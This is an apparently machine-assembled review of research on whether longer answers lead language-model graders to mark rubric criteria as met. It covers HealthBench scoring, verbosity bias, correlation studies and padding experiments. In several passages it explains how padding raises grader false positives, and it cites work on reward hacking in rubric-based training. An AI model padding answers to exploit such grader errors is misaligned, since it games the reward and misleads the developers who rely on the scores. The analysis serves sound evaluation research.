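# How response length affects whether language-model graders judge rubric criteria as met

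## How language models grade criteria, and how length can change a verdict

A rubric is a list of criteria for marking a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics, and people who build and test language models now use them because most of what users ask a chatbot has no answer key. A short program can check the final number in a maths problem but not a reply to a parent worried about a child's fever, and having a doctor read every reply from every model costs too much. So experts write down, for each question, what a good answer should contain and what it should avoid. A second language model, the grader, then decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Developers use the totals to rank models and as rewards in training, so the next model learns to do whatever raises the total.

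Longer answers tend to get higher total scores. They may deserve them, since an answer with more content can meet more criteria. But the grader may also be marking criteria as met when they aren't, or the rubric may contain nothing that a long answer could lose points for. Distinguishing these possibilities requires being clear about what a verdict is and how verdicts add up to a score.

### One criterion, one verdict

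The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes holistic grading (one overall mark), analytic rubrics (a separate mark for each of several dimensions) and atomic rubrics, which break quality down into small statements that an answer either satisfies or doesn't.

HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, is a large example of the atomic kind. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test medical models and fully describes its scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, but never zero. The grader receives the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. It starts afresh for each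 criterion, so a rubric with thirteen criteria requires thirteen separate passes over the same answer.

*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of HealthBench for Japan, reproduces most of the grading prompt. Under that prompt, an answer must meet every part of a criterion, but if the criterion lists examples with "such as" or "including", the answer need not contain all of them. Both rules leave some judgment to the grader, and both matter when answers get long.

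A worked case makes the arithmetic clearer. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, show a clinician asking about a patient with haemophilia. The patient has a large joint bleed, the clotting-factor replacement hasn't stopped it, and blood pressure is falling. The paper comes from the company that makes the assistant under test, so it is more useful here for the rubric than for its claims about performance. The assistant's answer earned these verdicts:

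| Criterion | Points | Verdict | Counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help within the first one or two sentences | +10 | not met | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to call emergency help | −10 | met | −10 |
| Mentions fluid resuscitation | +7 | met | +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement and gives a specific dose | +8 | not met | 0 |

The score is a weighted sum divided by the most that an answer could earn:

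score = (points of all criteria marked "met") ÷ (sum of the positive points)

The points earned total −3. The positive points available total 25, because the denominator excludes the −10. The score is −3 ÷ 25, or −0.12.

The effect of a negative score depends on when scores are clipped. HealthBench's protocol averages the scores over all conversations, then clips the average to the range from 0 to 1, so a score of −0.12 lowers the average. The pseudocode in Ravichandran and colleagues' paper clips each answer's score instead, which turns the −0.12 into 0. Under that version, this answer could gain three more points, whether or not it deserved them, and its score would still be 0.

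*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula, which gives credit for every fault an answer avoids and divides by all the points, positive and negative alike. The haemophilia answer would then score 7 out of 35, or 0.20. The two formulas agree on the paper's own datasets because their rubrics have only positive weights. Comparing scores from different papers therefore requires checking which formula each paper uses.

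### What a wrong verdict does to the score

A grader gives a false positive when it marks a criterion as met and the answer does not meet it, and a false negative when it marks a criterion as not met and the answer does. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives an example of a false positive from a research-report task. The criterion required particular fields in one row of a table. The grader marked it as met, although the row had the market, the study period and the main conclusion but lacked some of the required fields.

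A false positive can lower an answer's score, because some criteria describe faults. These are penalty criteria, which deduct points when the grader marks them as met. *PRBench* (2025), a set of rubrics for legal and financial questions, includes the example "The response discusses IRC Section 355", for a prompt to which that section of the American tax code is irrelevant. A missed violation occurs when the fault is present but the grader overlooks it, so the answer keeps points that it should have lost.

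| Grader's error | On a criterion that awards points | On a penalty criterion |
|---|---|---|
| "Met", but the answer does not meet it (false positive) | raises the score | lowers the score |
| "Not met", but the answer does meet it (false negative) | lowers the score | raises the score (missed violation) |

A single grading error can change a score substantially. The haemophilia answer's score would have risen from −0.12 to 0.20 if the grader had wrongly accepted its vague remarks on dosing, or to 0.28 if the grader had failed to detect that the emergency call was missing.

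A penalty criterion counts as met when the response has the fault it describes, which is confusing enough that the HealthBench prompt includes two worked examples. One uses the criterion "Is overly verbose" and instructs the grader to mark it false for a good answer. Rubric writers can therefore penalize length if they want to.

Measuring a grader's errors requires a correct verdict to compare against, and experts don't always agree on one. Hisada and colleagues had pairs of physicians judge the same answers against the same criteria. On the 911 items where both saw identical wording, the two agreed 75.6% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.51. The team settled the disagreements in a further review and tested its graders against the settled labels. Other researchers use the combined verdict of several strong models as their reference. In both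 cases, the verdict treated as correct is the result of a more careful process.

Graders can also give different verdicts on the same answer. When Hisada and colleagues graded the same answers twice on criteria with identical text and points, 7.3% of the verdicts changed. If a researcher lengthens an answer and one verdict flips, that flip alone is very weak evidence that length caused the change.

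A bad criterion is a separate problem. In the original HealthBench, the Japanese team found one that deducted 8 points for first-aid instructions that a patient should receive. Even when a grader correctly marks that criterion as met, the resulting score is wrong.

### Three ways for a longer answer to score higher

A longer answer can meet more criteria because it contains more relevant content. Adding a sentence with a correct dose to the haemophilia answer earns it another 8 points, as it should. Hisada and colleagues report what may be a case of this. Answers from a small Japanese model, LLM-jp 4.1 8B, had a median length of 1,060 characters, against 4,434 for the reasoning version of its predecessor, and its rate of meeting completeness criteria was lower by 0.246. They think overall brevity is the more plausible reason. It would be unsurprising if shorter answers left things out, but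 this explanation calls for some caution because the two generations of the model differ in more than length.

The grader may also credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet. Mahmoud and colleagues collected cases in which a grader passed a criterion and a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected it, and sorted them by the type of error. In some cases, the criterion required two things and the answer had only one. In others, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never stated, or passed an answer that was merely on the right topic or contained a related idea instead of the required one.

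Extra text could make each of these errors more likely. A long answer touches more topics, meets one half of more two-part criteria, and gives the grader more context from which to infer what is missing. The haemophilia answer, for example, discusses factor replacement and tells the clinician to adjust the dosage to measured factor levels, but never gives a dose. Three more paragraphs about monitoring would make it look more like an answer that does. This mechanism is a conjecture, and only an experiment can show how often it happens. Length could also lower the score if the grader misses a required statement buried in the text. If the buried item is a fault, the grader misses a violation and the score goes up.

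Even when every verdict is correct, the score can favour a long answer too much because the rubric has no criterion for how length harms the reader. A clinician with a bleeding patient has to find the useful line among forty others. A longer answer also makes more claims, so there are more chances of a false one that no criterion covers. The haemophilia rubric penalises some of this by requiring the call for help in the first two sentences, but many rubrics penalise none of it. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a general framework for rubric grading and applies it to ResearcherBench, a set of 65 research questions with 931 criteria. The weights are all positive, from 1 for a nice-to-have detail to 3 for a core finding. If such criteria only reward the presence of something, extra text can't lower an answer's score unless it leads the grader to fail a criterion it would otherwise have passed.

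Of these explanations, only the false positives are grader error. Mahmoud and colleagues make the same distinction, using "verifier failure" for credit that better graders would refuse and "rubric-design limitations" for rubrics that favour answers that strong judges rate as worse overall when working without the rubric. A more accurate grader removes false positives but does not correct for a drawback that the rubric leaves out.

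An example with invented numbers shows how easily the explanations can be confused. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each, and an answer meets four of them. The grader passes every criterion the answer meets, but also wrongly passes 5% of unmet criteria. The six unmet criteria then add 0.3 points on average, so the expected score is 4.3 out of 10. If padding the answer with irrelevant text raises the false-positive rate to 20%, the unmet criteria add 1.2 points on average, and the expected score rises to 5.2.

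| Answer (all figures invented) | Criteria really met | False-positive rate on the rest | Expected score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5% | 4.3 |
| Padded | 4 | 20% | 5.2 |
| Longer, one real addition | 5 | 5% | 5.25 |
| Longer, two real additions | 6 | 5% | 6.2 |

A rise in the expected score from 4.3 to about 5.2 doesn't show whether the answer got better, because padding and one good new point would each produce it. The 6.2 in the last row isn't safe evidence of quality either, since padding that raised the false-positive rate to about 37% would produce the same score. The score also doesn't account for the reader's time. If one answer meets six criteria in a hundred words and another meets the same six in a thousand, both have an expected score of 6.2 at the same error rate, even though the second takes much longer to read.

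In general, the expected score is m + (n − m) × p, where n is the number of criteria, m is the number the answer really meets, and p is the false-positive rate on the rest. When p rises from 5% to 20%, an answer that meets nine of ten criteria gains only 0.15 points, while an answer that meets just one gains 1.35. If padding raises the false-positive rate equally for all answers, the worst answers gain most and the gap between good and bad ones shrinks.

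These figures are also averages. With six unmet criteria and a 20% rate, about one padded answer in four would get no false positives at all (assuming that the errors are independent), so you can learn almost nothing from a single answer. The rate also depends on how it is defined. The 5% above counts false positives as a share of the criteria that the answer fails to meet. Mahmoud and colleagues count them as a share of all verdicts, which would give the same imaginary grader a rate of 3%.

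To tell the explanations apart, researchers must either check the verdicts against a better reference or lengthen answers in a way that cannot change what they cover. They must also measure the burden on the reader separately, outside the rubric.

### From comparing two answers to checking one

Researchers first studied the effect of length in pairwise comparison, where a language model reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. They call a preference for the longer answer, even when it is no better, verbosity bias. In an early test, Zheng and colleagues (2023) lengthened answers that were lists by repeating the items. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) reports that in that test GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the lengthened answers more than 90% of the time, and GPT-4 less than 10%.

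Saito and colleagues ran a less artificial test. They had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii, and asked GPT-4 to compare pairs of them in both orders. When the difference in length was large, GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer. They noted that this doesn't prove bias, since the longer answers may have been better.

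So they used a dataset of human choices between pairs of chatbot conversations to measure how often GPT-4 disagreed with the human. It disagreed far more often when the human had preferred the shorter conversation. They measured verbosity bias as the disagreement rate in those cases minus the rate when the human had preferred the longer conversation. The result was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. Humans in that dataset also tended to prefer longer answers, so the figure measures how much more the models favour length than people do. It doesn't measure whether people were right to favour length at all.

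Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to identify what judges respond to when they favour longer answers. They split the quality behind a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats a reference answer, into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and freedom from toxic language. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which grows with length. They measured it with conditional entropy, which is roughly how much of the text is unpredictable given the question.

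Then they varied one part while trying to hold the other still. Pasting the same GPT-4 answer three times over triples its length and adds no information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details also lost. Detailed answers, on the other hand, won 65.8% of comparisons and concise ones only 16.0%. Human judges gave 61.6% and 10.8%, so on this point GPT-4 was not far from people. Much of the penalty on brevity came from the length of the opponent. When the concise answers faced reference answers of similar length, the human figure rose from 10.8% to 29.6%. (The pairwise benchmark AlpacaEval has a length-controlled version that deals with the problem by statistical adjustment instead.)

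In Hu and colleagues' experiments, answers won by containing more information, and length alone did not help them. However, the split between length and information is an assumption. GPT-4 also both wrote the reference answers and judged the main comparisons. Finally, conditional entropy can't distinguish information that someone needs from information that is merely new.

That last weakness is one reason why none of this applies directly to rubrics. A pairwise judge may reward any interesting extra fact, but a rubric grader that works correctly gives no credit for a fact that no criterion mentions. A pairwise judge also has to choose between two answers, and when they are about equally good, length may be one of the few visible differences. A rubric grader judges one answer on a narrow question, without a shorter answer to compare it with.

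Some evidence suggests that the effect of length depends on whether the grader compares two answers or judges one alone. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that graders' preference for verbosity is stronger when they compare two answers than when they judge each alone. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) similarly found that assertive, long-winded or flattering wording changed pairwise choices more often than it changed scores given to single answers. But Saito and colleagues cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 favoured short summaries on faithfulness and coverage, and did so strongly only when it graded one summary at a time.

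These results are encouraging for rubric grading but don't test it directly, because they concern scores for whole answers rather than yes/no verdicts on, for example, whether an answer gives a specific dose. Rubrics also add a vulnerability, because a grader with even a small error rate could make a mistake on each criterion in the list. Graders can also be biased on narrow questions. Chen and colleagues' survey describes work by Pombal and colleagues in which graders passed wrong answers from their own model family at rates of up to 50% on entirely objective criteria.

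## Correlations between answer length and rubric scores

The easiest way to look for an effect of length is to count the words in answers that models have already written and compare the counts with the scores. This doesn't require editing answers or training a model. But long answers often do meet more of the rubric, so good grading and bad grading can produce the same correlation.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example of how strongly length and score can correlate under perfect grading. The researchers built 210 responses and scored each on ten elements. They had deliberately included or omitted each element, so they knew the correct verdicts without anyone labeling the responses. The number of sentences in a response correlated with the true total score at r = 0.63 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). A grader that made no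 mistakes would therefore show the same correlation between length and score on these responses.

The grader they tested got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong on the 180 responses it scored in full, and it credited an average of 0.46 too many elements per response. With ten verdicts per response, that excess is 4.6% of verdicts, so nearly all of the errors must have been false positives. The average response lacked about four and a half elements, so the grader wrongly passed roughly one in ten of the missing ones.

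If a grader wrongly marks unmet criteria as met at the same rate for every answer, it raises the worst answers' scores most, because they have the most unmet criteria. In this bank the worst answers tend to be short, so this leniency weakens the correlation between length and score and can't explain why longer answers score higher. Such errors strengthen the correlation only if their rate rises with length, and the raw correlation isn't enough to tell whether it does.

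### What the comparison holds constant

Published correlations range from about zero to above 0.7, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the researchers compared. Some of the weakest correlations come from comparing answers to different tasks. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark that grades descriptions of images, reports r = −0.079 for captions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and 0.172 for captions by Kimi K2.6. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of at most 0.15 for each model it checked. Answers that its grader scored 7 were shorter on average than those scored 6, and GPT-5 did not benefit from writing two to four times as much as the models trained for the benchmark.

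*PerceptionRubrics* concludes that its benchmark "effectively decouples verbosity from evaluation outcomes". This conclusion is too strong. A crowded picture, for example, needs a longer description and is also harder to describe correctly. If hard tasks call for long answers and earn low scores, the overall correlation can hide an advantage that longer answers have on any given task.

*NoeVera* (2026), an evaluation of an AI system of that name, is a better counterexample because it shows that the correlation between length and score can be low, at least with some rubrics. Two graders from different model families scored each response between 0 and 1, and the rank correlation between length and score was 0.18 in one set of results. A regression that allowed for differences between tasks changed the system's scores by less than 0.01. Extra text may have added little to scores because the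 rubrics credit correct decisions with suitable caveats, and the team removed six criteria that rewarded the mere use of a tool.

### Several replies to the same conversation

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) compared replies to the same task. It has 718 simulated conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For each conversation, a model drafted a rubric and a clinician heavily revised it. The rubrics contain 6,901 criteria in total, with weights from 1 to 20. Twenty-five models replied to every conversation three times. Three graders (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) voted yes or no on each criterion, and the majority decided. The score is the weighted share of criteria met, from 0 to 1.

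To remove differences between tasks, the team subtracted each task's average from both the score and the logarithm of the reply's word count. On a logarithmic scale, going from 100 to 200 words counts as much as going from 200 to 400. The adjusted values correlated at r = 0.43, which means length is associated with about 18% (r²) of the variation in score among replies to the same conversation.

Part of that correlation could come from differences between models, since a strong model may both write more and give better support. Rein and colleagues therefore also compared each model's three attempts at the same task. The correlation fell to 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation, but a model still tended to score higher on its longer attempts.

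The 0.26 is the more useful figure because the model's general ability is the same in every attempt. It still doesn't isolate the effect of length on the grader. If the model adds a safety plan in one attempt, that reply is longer and also deserves more points. In the 419 conversations with several turns, the models also rewrote their earlier replies on each attempt, so the final replies answered slightly different conversations.

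The association varies a lot across the seven dimensions that the criteria cover. The last column below shows how often pairs of clinicians gave the same verdict when they labelled a sample by hand.

| Dimension | Correlation with length, within task | Agreement between clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Compassionate engagement | 0.40 | 79.7% |
| Identification of the distress | 0.31 | 75.1% |
| Disclaimers | 0.28 | 92.8% |
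| De-escalation | 0.27 | 80.9% |
| Actionable resources | 0.19 | 89.5% |
| Avoiding moralization | 0.00 | 85.9% |
| Harmless response | −0.04 | 84.4% |

Longer replies score higher on criteria that require a reply to do something, but length doesn't correlate with scores on criteria that require it to avoid something. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same split between presence-based and absence-based criteria. The zero correlations need careful interpretation because the median model already passed 98.2% of the moralization criteria and 94.5% of the harmlessness ones, and a criterion that nearly every reply passes can't correlate strongly with anything. The correlations would also be zero if long replies contained more faults and the graders missed the extra ones.

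Among the criteria that reward doing something, the two dimensions most strongly correlated with length are also the two on which clinicians agreed least. Whether a reply shows enough compassion is a matter of judgment, and three more warm sentences might lead a grader to mark the criterion as met. It is much easier to check whether a reply names a particular crisis service, and the correlation there is only 0.19. This pattern could arise because graders give undeserved credit to long replies on vague criteria, or because showing compassion takes more words. Disclaimers don't fit the pattern, since clinicians agreed on them most and the correlation is still 0.28.

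Rein and colleagues also measured how often replies that met every criterion for recognising the crisis missed at least one resource that the clinician had called for. Among the shortest quarter of replies, 36.5% missed one, compared with 33.7% among the longest quarter. Longer replies were apparently only slightly more likely to include the specific service or safety step that the rubric required.

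The ranking of models is more sensitive to length. Muse Spark 1.2 came first with a score of 0.884 and also wrote the longest replies, with a median of 747 words against 320 for the whole group. Llama 4 Maverick wrote the shortest, at 111 words, and came last with 0.412. The team fitted one straight line through all the within-task differences in score and log length. After they removed that trend, Muse Spark 1.2 dropped to seventh with 0.777, and GPT-5.6 Terra took the lead with 0.807. The adjusted ranking has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the original, and no model moved by more than six places.

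If the average reply was about as long as the median one, the adjustment took away roughly 0.09 for each doubling of length. Rein and colleagues think this probably over-corrects. Clinicians asked for a crisis line, a safety plan and a question about access to means, all of which add length, so removing everything that goes with length also removes some of the credit for that content. The trend line also mixes in differences between models, so if better models happen to write more, the adjustment penalises them for being better. A fair ranking might put Muse Spark 1.2 somewhere between first and seventh, though this isn't guaranteed.

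None of the seven dimensions covers brevity or ease of reading, so the score also doesn't show whether a 747-word reply suits a person in crisis. The closest evidence comes from three clinicians who said whether they would send 492 replies. By the clinicians' own labels, the replies they would send met 66.5% of criteria and the others met 58.2%. That is the expected direction, but the clinicians agreed with one another on these ratings barely more than chance would predict.

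### Doubling the length of a medical answer

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether graders favour their own answers, but also examined length. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions that practising US physicians had submitted to an online service (the Real-POCQi dataset), and the same eight models then graded the answers. Each grader saw all eight answers to a question at once, without the models' names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked the eight from best to worst.

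The models also conducted 200 consultations with a simulated patient (MedSP1000). The graders scored the same conversations truncated after two, four, six and eight turns.

The length analysis compares answers within the same question and the same grader. It also accounts for which model wrote the answer and where the answer stood in the list. So it asks, in effect, what happens when a model writes more than it usually does relative to the others. The estimates for a doubling of length, with 95% confidence intervals, are:

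| Material | Change in rubric score | Places gained in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Real-POCQi | +0.59 (0.53 to 0.64) | 1.31 (1.20 to 1.43) |
| MedSP1000, 2 turns | +0.68 (0.56 to 0.80) | 1.66 (1.39 to 1.93) |
| MedSP1000, 4 turns | +1.15 (1.01 to 1.29) | 2.83 (2.53 to 3.13) |
| MedSP1000, 6 turns | +1.23 (1.09 to 1.36) | 3.00 (2.69 to 3.30) |
| MedSP1000, 8 turns | +1.15 (0.99 to 1.30) | 2.70 (2.34 to 3.04) |

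A doubling of length goes with a gain of between one and three places in a ranking of eight answers, where the largest possible move is seven. The score column is harder to interpret because the paper uses both the mean of the five marks (0 to 5) and their sum (0 to 25) and doesn't label which one this table reports. A change of +0.59 is about 12% of the range if the scores are means, but just over 2% if they are sums.

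The intervals are narrow, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Self-preference isn't an obvious one either, since graders favoured their own answers less, not more, when those Real-POCQi answers were longer than usual. (In the consultations it went the other way.)

The estimates can't separate points earned by better content from points given for length alone. Completeness is one of the five criteria, and a fuller answer should score higher on it. If that answer includes references, it should also score higher on source quality and verifiability. In the consultations, more text may mean that the model asked more questions or gave more advice, which could be why the estimates jump between two turns and four. Ansari and colleagues leave open whether the gain comes from added detail, needless verbosity or both. Their physician review, which might help to decide this, is incomplete.

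The figures are also a poor guide to yes/no rubrics. A grader's general impression of an answer can affect a 0-to-5 completeness score far more than a verdict on whether the answer gives a specific dose. These graders also saw the shorter answers for comparison, and Jeong and colleagues found a stronger preference for verbosity under that condition.

### When wordy writers do no better

Answer length and rubric scores can correlate strongly within every question but show no correlation across writers' averages. Lin (2026) reports such a case in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* and concludes from it that the graders had no preference for length.

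Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, giving six answers per question. The same six configurations graded every answer three times. The graders had official answers for 16 questions and published scoring criteria with defined levels for 18. Scores are shares of full marks.

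Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher. For each of the six graders, the median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74. But the Sonnet family's answers were longer than the Luna family's and did not score higher overall. The three sets of answers from Luna averaged about 230 characters, with a mean score of 0.875, and the three from Sonnet averaged about 520 characters, with a mean score of 0.868.

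Lin calls this an aggregation reversal, also known as Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds inside each group disappears or turns round when someone combines the groups. It can look impossible here, because both models answered exactly the same questions. Some invented figures show how it works:

| Question (all figures invented) | Terse writer | Wordy writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 characters, 0.6 | 400 characters, 0.7 |
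| 2 | 100 characters, 0.8 | 400 characters, 0.9 |
| 3 | 500 characters, 1.0 | 450 characters, 0.8 |
| Average | 233 characters, 0.8 | 417 characters, 0.8 |

The longer answer scores higher on every question. The wordy writer scores slightly higher on two questions, but the terse writer had a lot to say on the third and wins it by enough to make their average scores equal. In this example, high scores go with writing a lot on a particular question, and being wordy in general doesn't help.

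Lin interprets the real data similarly. Within a question, the answer that covers more of the rubric is both longer and better, so length indicates coverage. It no longer does when comparing two writing styles, because one model uses more words to say the same thing. Luna's scores alone provide some support for this, rising from 0.790 at low effort to 0.934 at high effort while its answers stayed about the same length. At high effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's, which averaged 538.

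This shows that graders can tell good short answers from bad short ones, but not that they ignore length. If Sonnet's answers deserved 0.83 and the graders added 0.04 for length, the family means would be the same as they are now. It would be a bit of a coincidence for weaker content and a length bonus to offset each other this way, but a plausible one, because the comparison between families is a single comparison between two models.

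The two models' mean scores are also equal partly because they average all three effort settings. Luna's scores rose with effort while Sonnet's barely changed, so Sonnet must have been ahead by around 0.07 at low effort. An experiment with only the low setting would have shown Sonnet, the wordier model, scoring higher, and one with only the high setting would have shown it scoring lower.

Each within-question correlation rests on only six answers, which weakens the evidence. The essays, where one would most expect length to impress a grader, barely separated the six writers, whose scores were within 0.04 of one another. No human marked the answers. Lin did check the ends of the scale, where an empty sheet scored zero every time and a sheet of official answers averaged 0.990, but undeserved credit for length would show up among partly correct answers in the middle.

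Agreement among the graders does not rule out a shared preference for length. In Lin's data, differences between answers explain 95.6% of the variance in scores, and differences between graders explain only 0.2%. A length preference shared by all six graders would count towards the 95.6%. Shared errors are common. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, examined the most confident mistakes of two specialised classifiers that return verdicts without written reasoning. Ordinary language-model graders repeated more than 85% of those mistakes, whereas independent errors would have coincided about half the time.

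Lin's result is good evidence that graders with an official answer to check against don't give a large, general bonus for wordiness. A bonus of a few percent of full marks, or one confined to vague criteria, would be hard to detect in these data.

### Setting the grader beside human raters

Longer answers may score higher because they contain more relevant content. One way to account for this is to compare how strongly the grader's scores and human raters' scores correlate with length on the same texts. If longer essays tend to be better, both sets of scores should rise with length. Neither correlation means much alone, but the difference between them measures how the grader departs from the human raters.

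In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) make this comparison on three collections of student essays, with Llama 3.1 70B as the grader. One collection, ASAP 2.0, has a single overall score per essay, while the other two have separate scores for traits such as organization or grammar.

| Collection | Essays | Scale | Human scores and length | Grader's scores and length |
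|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | 24,728 | 1 to 6, one overall score | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| DREsS | 8,487 | 1 to 5, three traits | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| ELLIPSE | 6,482 | 1 to 5, six traits | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The grader's correlation of 0.47 with answer length on ASAP 2.0 does not by itself show a length bias, because human scores follow length far more closely there. On ELLIPSE the correlation is lower, at 0.33, but the grader favours length more than people do.

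Correlations also depend on how noisy the scores are, so it helps to convert them into points. With the paper's standard deviations, an extra 100 words on ASAP 2.0 is associated with about 0.48 more points from human raters and 0.23 to 0.29 more from the grader, depending on which of the paper's two prompts the correlation belongs to. The grader's scores therefore rise by roughly 0.2 points less per 100 words than the human raters' scores. On ELLIPSE, the same calculation with typical trait figures shows the grader's scores rising faster than the human raters' scores, but only by 0.02 or 0.03 points per 100 words.

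Kucia and colleagues conclude from ASAP 2.0 that the grader follows the rubric more strictly than humans do and is less likely to confuse length with quality. That may be right, but other explanations also fit the figures. Schoolchildren who can sustain an argument write more, so much of the 0.71 correlation between length and human scores may reflect real differences in quality. A grader that is worse at recognising good essays, or that gives mostly middling marks, would also score long essays lower than humans do, because long essays are often the good ones. The grader's scores did have a narrower spread than the human scores for nearly every trait.

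Human raters are thus a useful but not neutral reference. If both they and the grader overvalue length, comparing their scores will not reveal the bias they share. The essays are also an easier test for a grader than chatbot answers, because they averaged 330 to 430 words and were written by students who had not been trained to score well with a language model. Their traits were also scored on a five-point scale rather than given yes/no verdicts.

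### Verdicts that people have checked

The most direct test for false positives would use verdicts on single criteria. It would take the criteria that careful human labellers marked as unmet and compare how often the grader passed them in short and long answers. A higher rate for long answers would be evidence that the grader makes this error more often on them, and researchers would not have to guess how much of a total score was earned. No published study appears to report this comparison.

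Several studies have the human labels needed to compare grader error rates by answer length, but may have too few errors. For *BLUEX v2* (2026), a set of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers labelled 200 criterion verdicts by hand. They agreed with each other on 94.5% of the verdicts. The grader agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% and with the other on 87.0%, and its most common error was a false positive. These rates correspond to 21 disagreements with the first reviewer and 26 with the second. Splitting either set into shorter and longer answers would leave about a dozen disagreements in each group, which is too few to compare error rates.

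*ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports with 2,593 criteria, reports agreement between people and graders for each system that wrote the reports and each model that graded them. For yes/no verdicts, the agreement scores (macro F1, where 1 is perfect) range from 0.72 to 0.76 and hardly differ between systems. These scores treat false positives and false negatives alike, so a grader could become more lenient on long reports without changing the scores much. Rao and Callison-Burch report accuracy by dataset. On HealthBench replies, their three main language-model graders matched the physicians' majority verdict 70% to 80% of the time.

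DistressBench may be the best place to try. Three clinicians labelled 2,908 pairs of a reply and a criterion, and Rein and colleagues report the grading panel's agreement with the clinicians by dimension. On the 1,500 pairs from conversations with several turns, the panel matched the clinicians' majority 91.2% of the time, which leaves about 130 errors. The labelled replies come from four models that differ in quality, and the benchmark's release includes the labels.

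Even that split might not isolate the effect of length. A long answer to a question about drug dosing is more likely than a short one to contain something close to the required dose, and graders make more mistakes on near misses. Long answers would then have a higher false-positive rate, which would inflate their scores, but padding an answer with irrelevant text might not have the same effect. Testing this requires changing an answer's length without changing what it covers.

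## Experiments that lengthen or pad the answer

Researchers can also change an answer's length themselves, instead of comparing answers that already differ in length. Some ask a model for a shorter or longer answer to the same question, while others edit a finished answer, and the two designs support different conclusions.

Asking a model for more detail produces realistic answers, because users and developers also ask for detail. But the model writes a new answer each time, and a longer answer usually contains more content. If the score goes up, the experiment shows that asking for detail raised it, but not whether the extra points come from better content or from grading errors.

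Researchers can edit an answer to make it longer without changing the content that the criteria ask for. Suppose a researcher adds a paragraph to the haemophilia answer that contains nothing any criterion asks for. Every criterion that was unmet before is still unmet, so a new verdict of "met" is either a false positive or the random variation that occurs when a grader grades the same text twice. However, edited answers can look artificial, and when a language model writes the added text, it is hard to guarantee that none of it is relevant to the criteria.

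### Asking for more detail

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked models for answers of different lengths on Med Evidence Bench, a Chinese-language medical benchmark. It has 852 standardized scenarios, which state a clinical question and the facts needed to answer it. Another 365 scenarios present a patient's full laboratory report, from which the model must identify the problem. Physicians wrote the criteria, and the open model gpt-oss-120b grades each one as met or not met. The score, from 0 to 1, is the share of available points the answers receive, but an answer with any of the rubric's listed safety-critical errors gets no points.

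The team drew a third of the scenarios at random and gave them to two models with three instructions. The instructions were to interpret the report "concisely but completely", simply to interpret it, and to interpret it in detail. For each model and type of scenario, the team fitted a straight line to the three points of average score against average length. The slopes below are gains in score per 1,000 characters, with 95% confidence intervals.

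| Model | Median length, concise | Median length, detailed | Slope, standardized scenarios | Slope, laboratory scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 505.5 | 1,904.5 | 0.079 (0.056 to 0.104) | 0.052 (0.033 to 0.071) |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 823.5 | 2,518.5 | 0.042 (0.024 to 0.060) | 0.057 (0.033 to 0.083) |

All four slopes are clearly above zero. At these rates, changing a few words in the prompt, from the concise instruction to the detailed one, raised each model's score by roughly 0.08 or 0.09, which is a large gain on scores of about 0.3.

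Zhao and colleagues caution that the slope combines the instruction's effect on length with its effect on content. Content probably matters here, because many criteria in the laboratory scenarios require an answer to state the clinical rule it relies on and name a source, such as a Chinese guideline, although the prompt asks for neither. Under the normal instruction, the ten models in the benchmark earned on average only 16.5% of those points. A model that has to give a detailed interpretation is more likely to mention its sources, and then it deserves the points. Breaking down the gain by type of criterion would help test this, but the paper reports the effect of length only for total scores.

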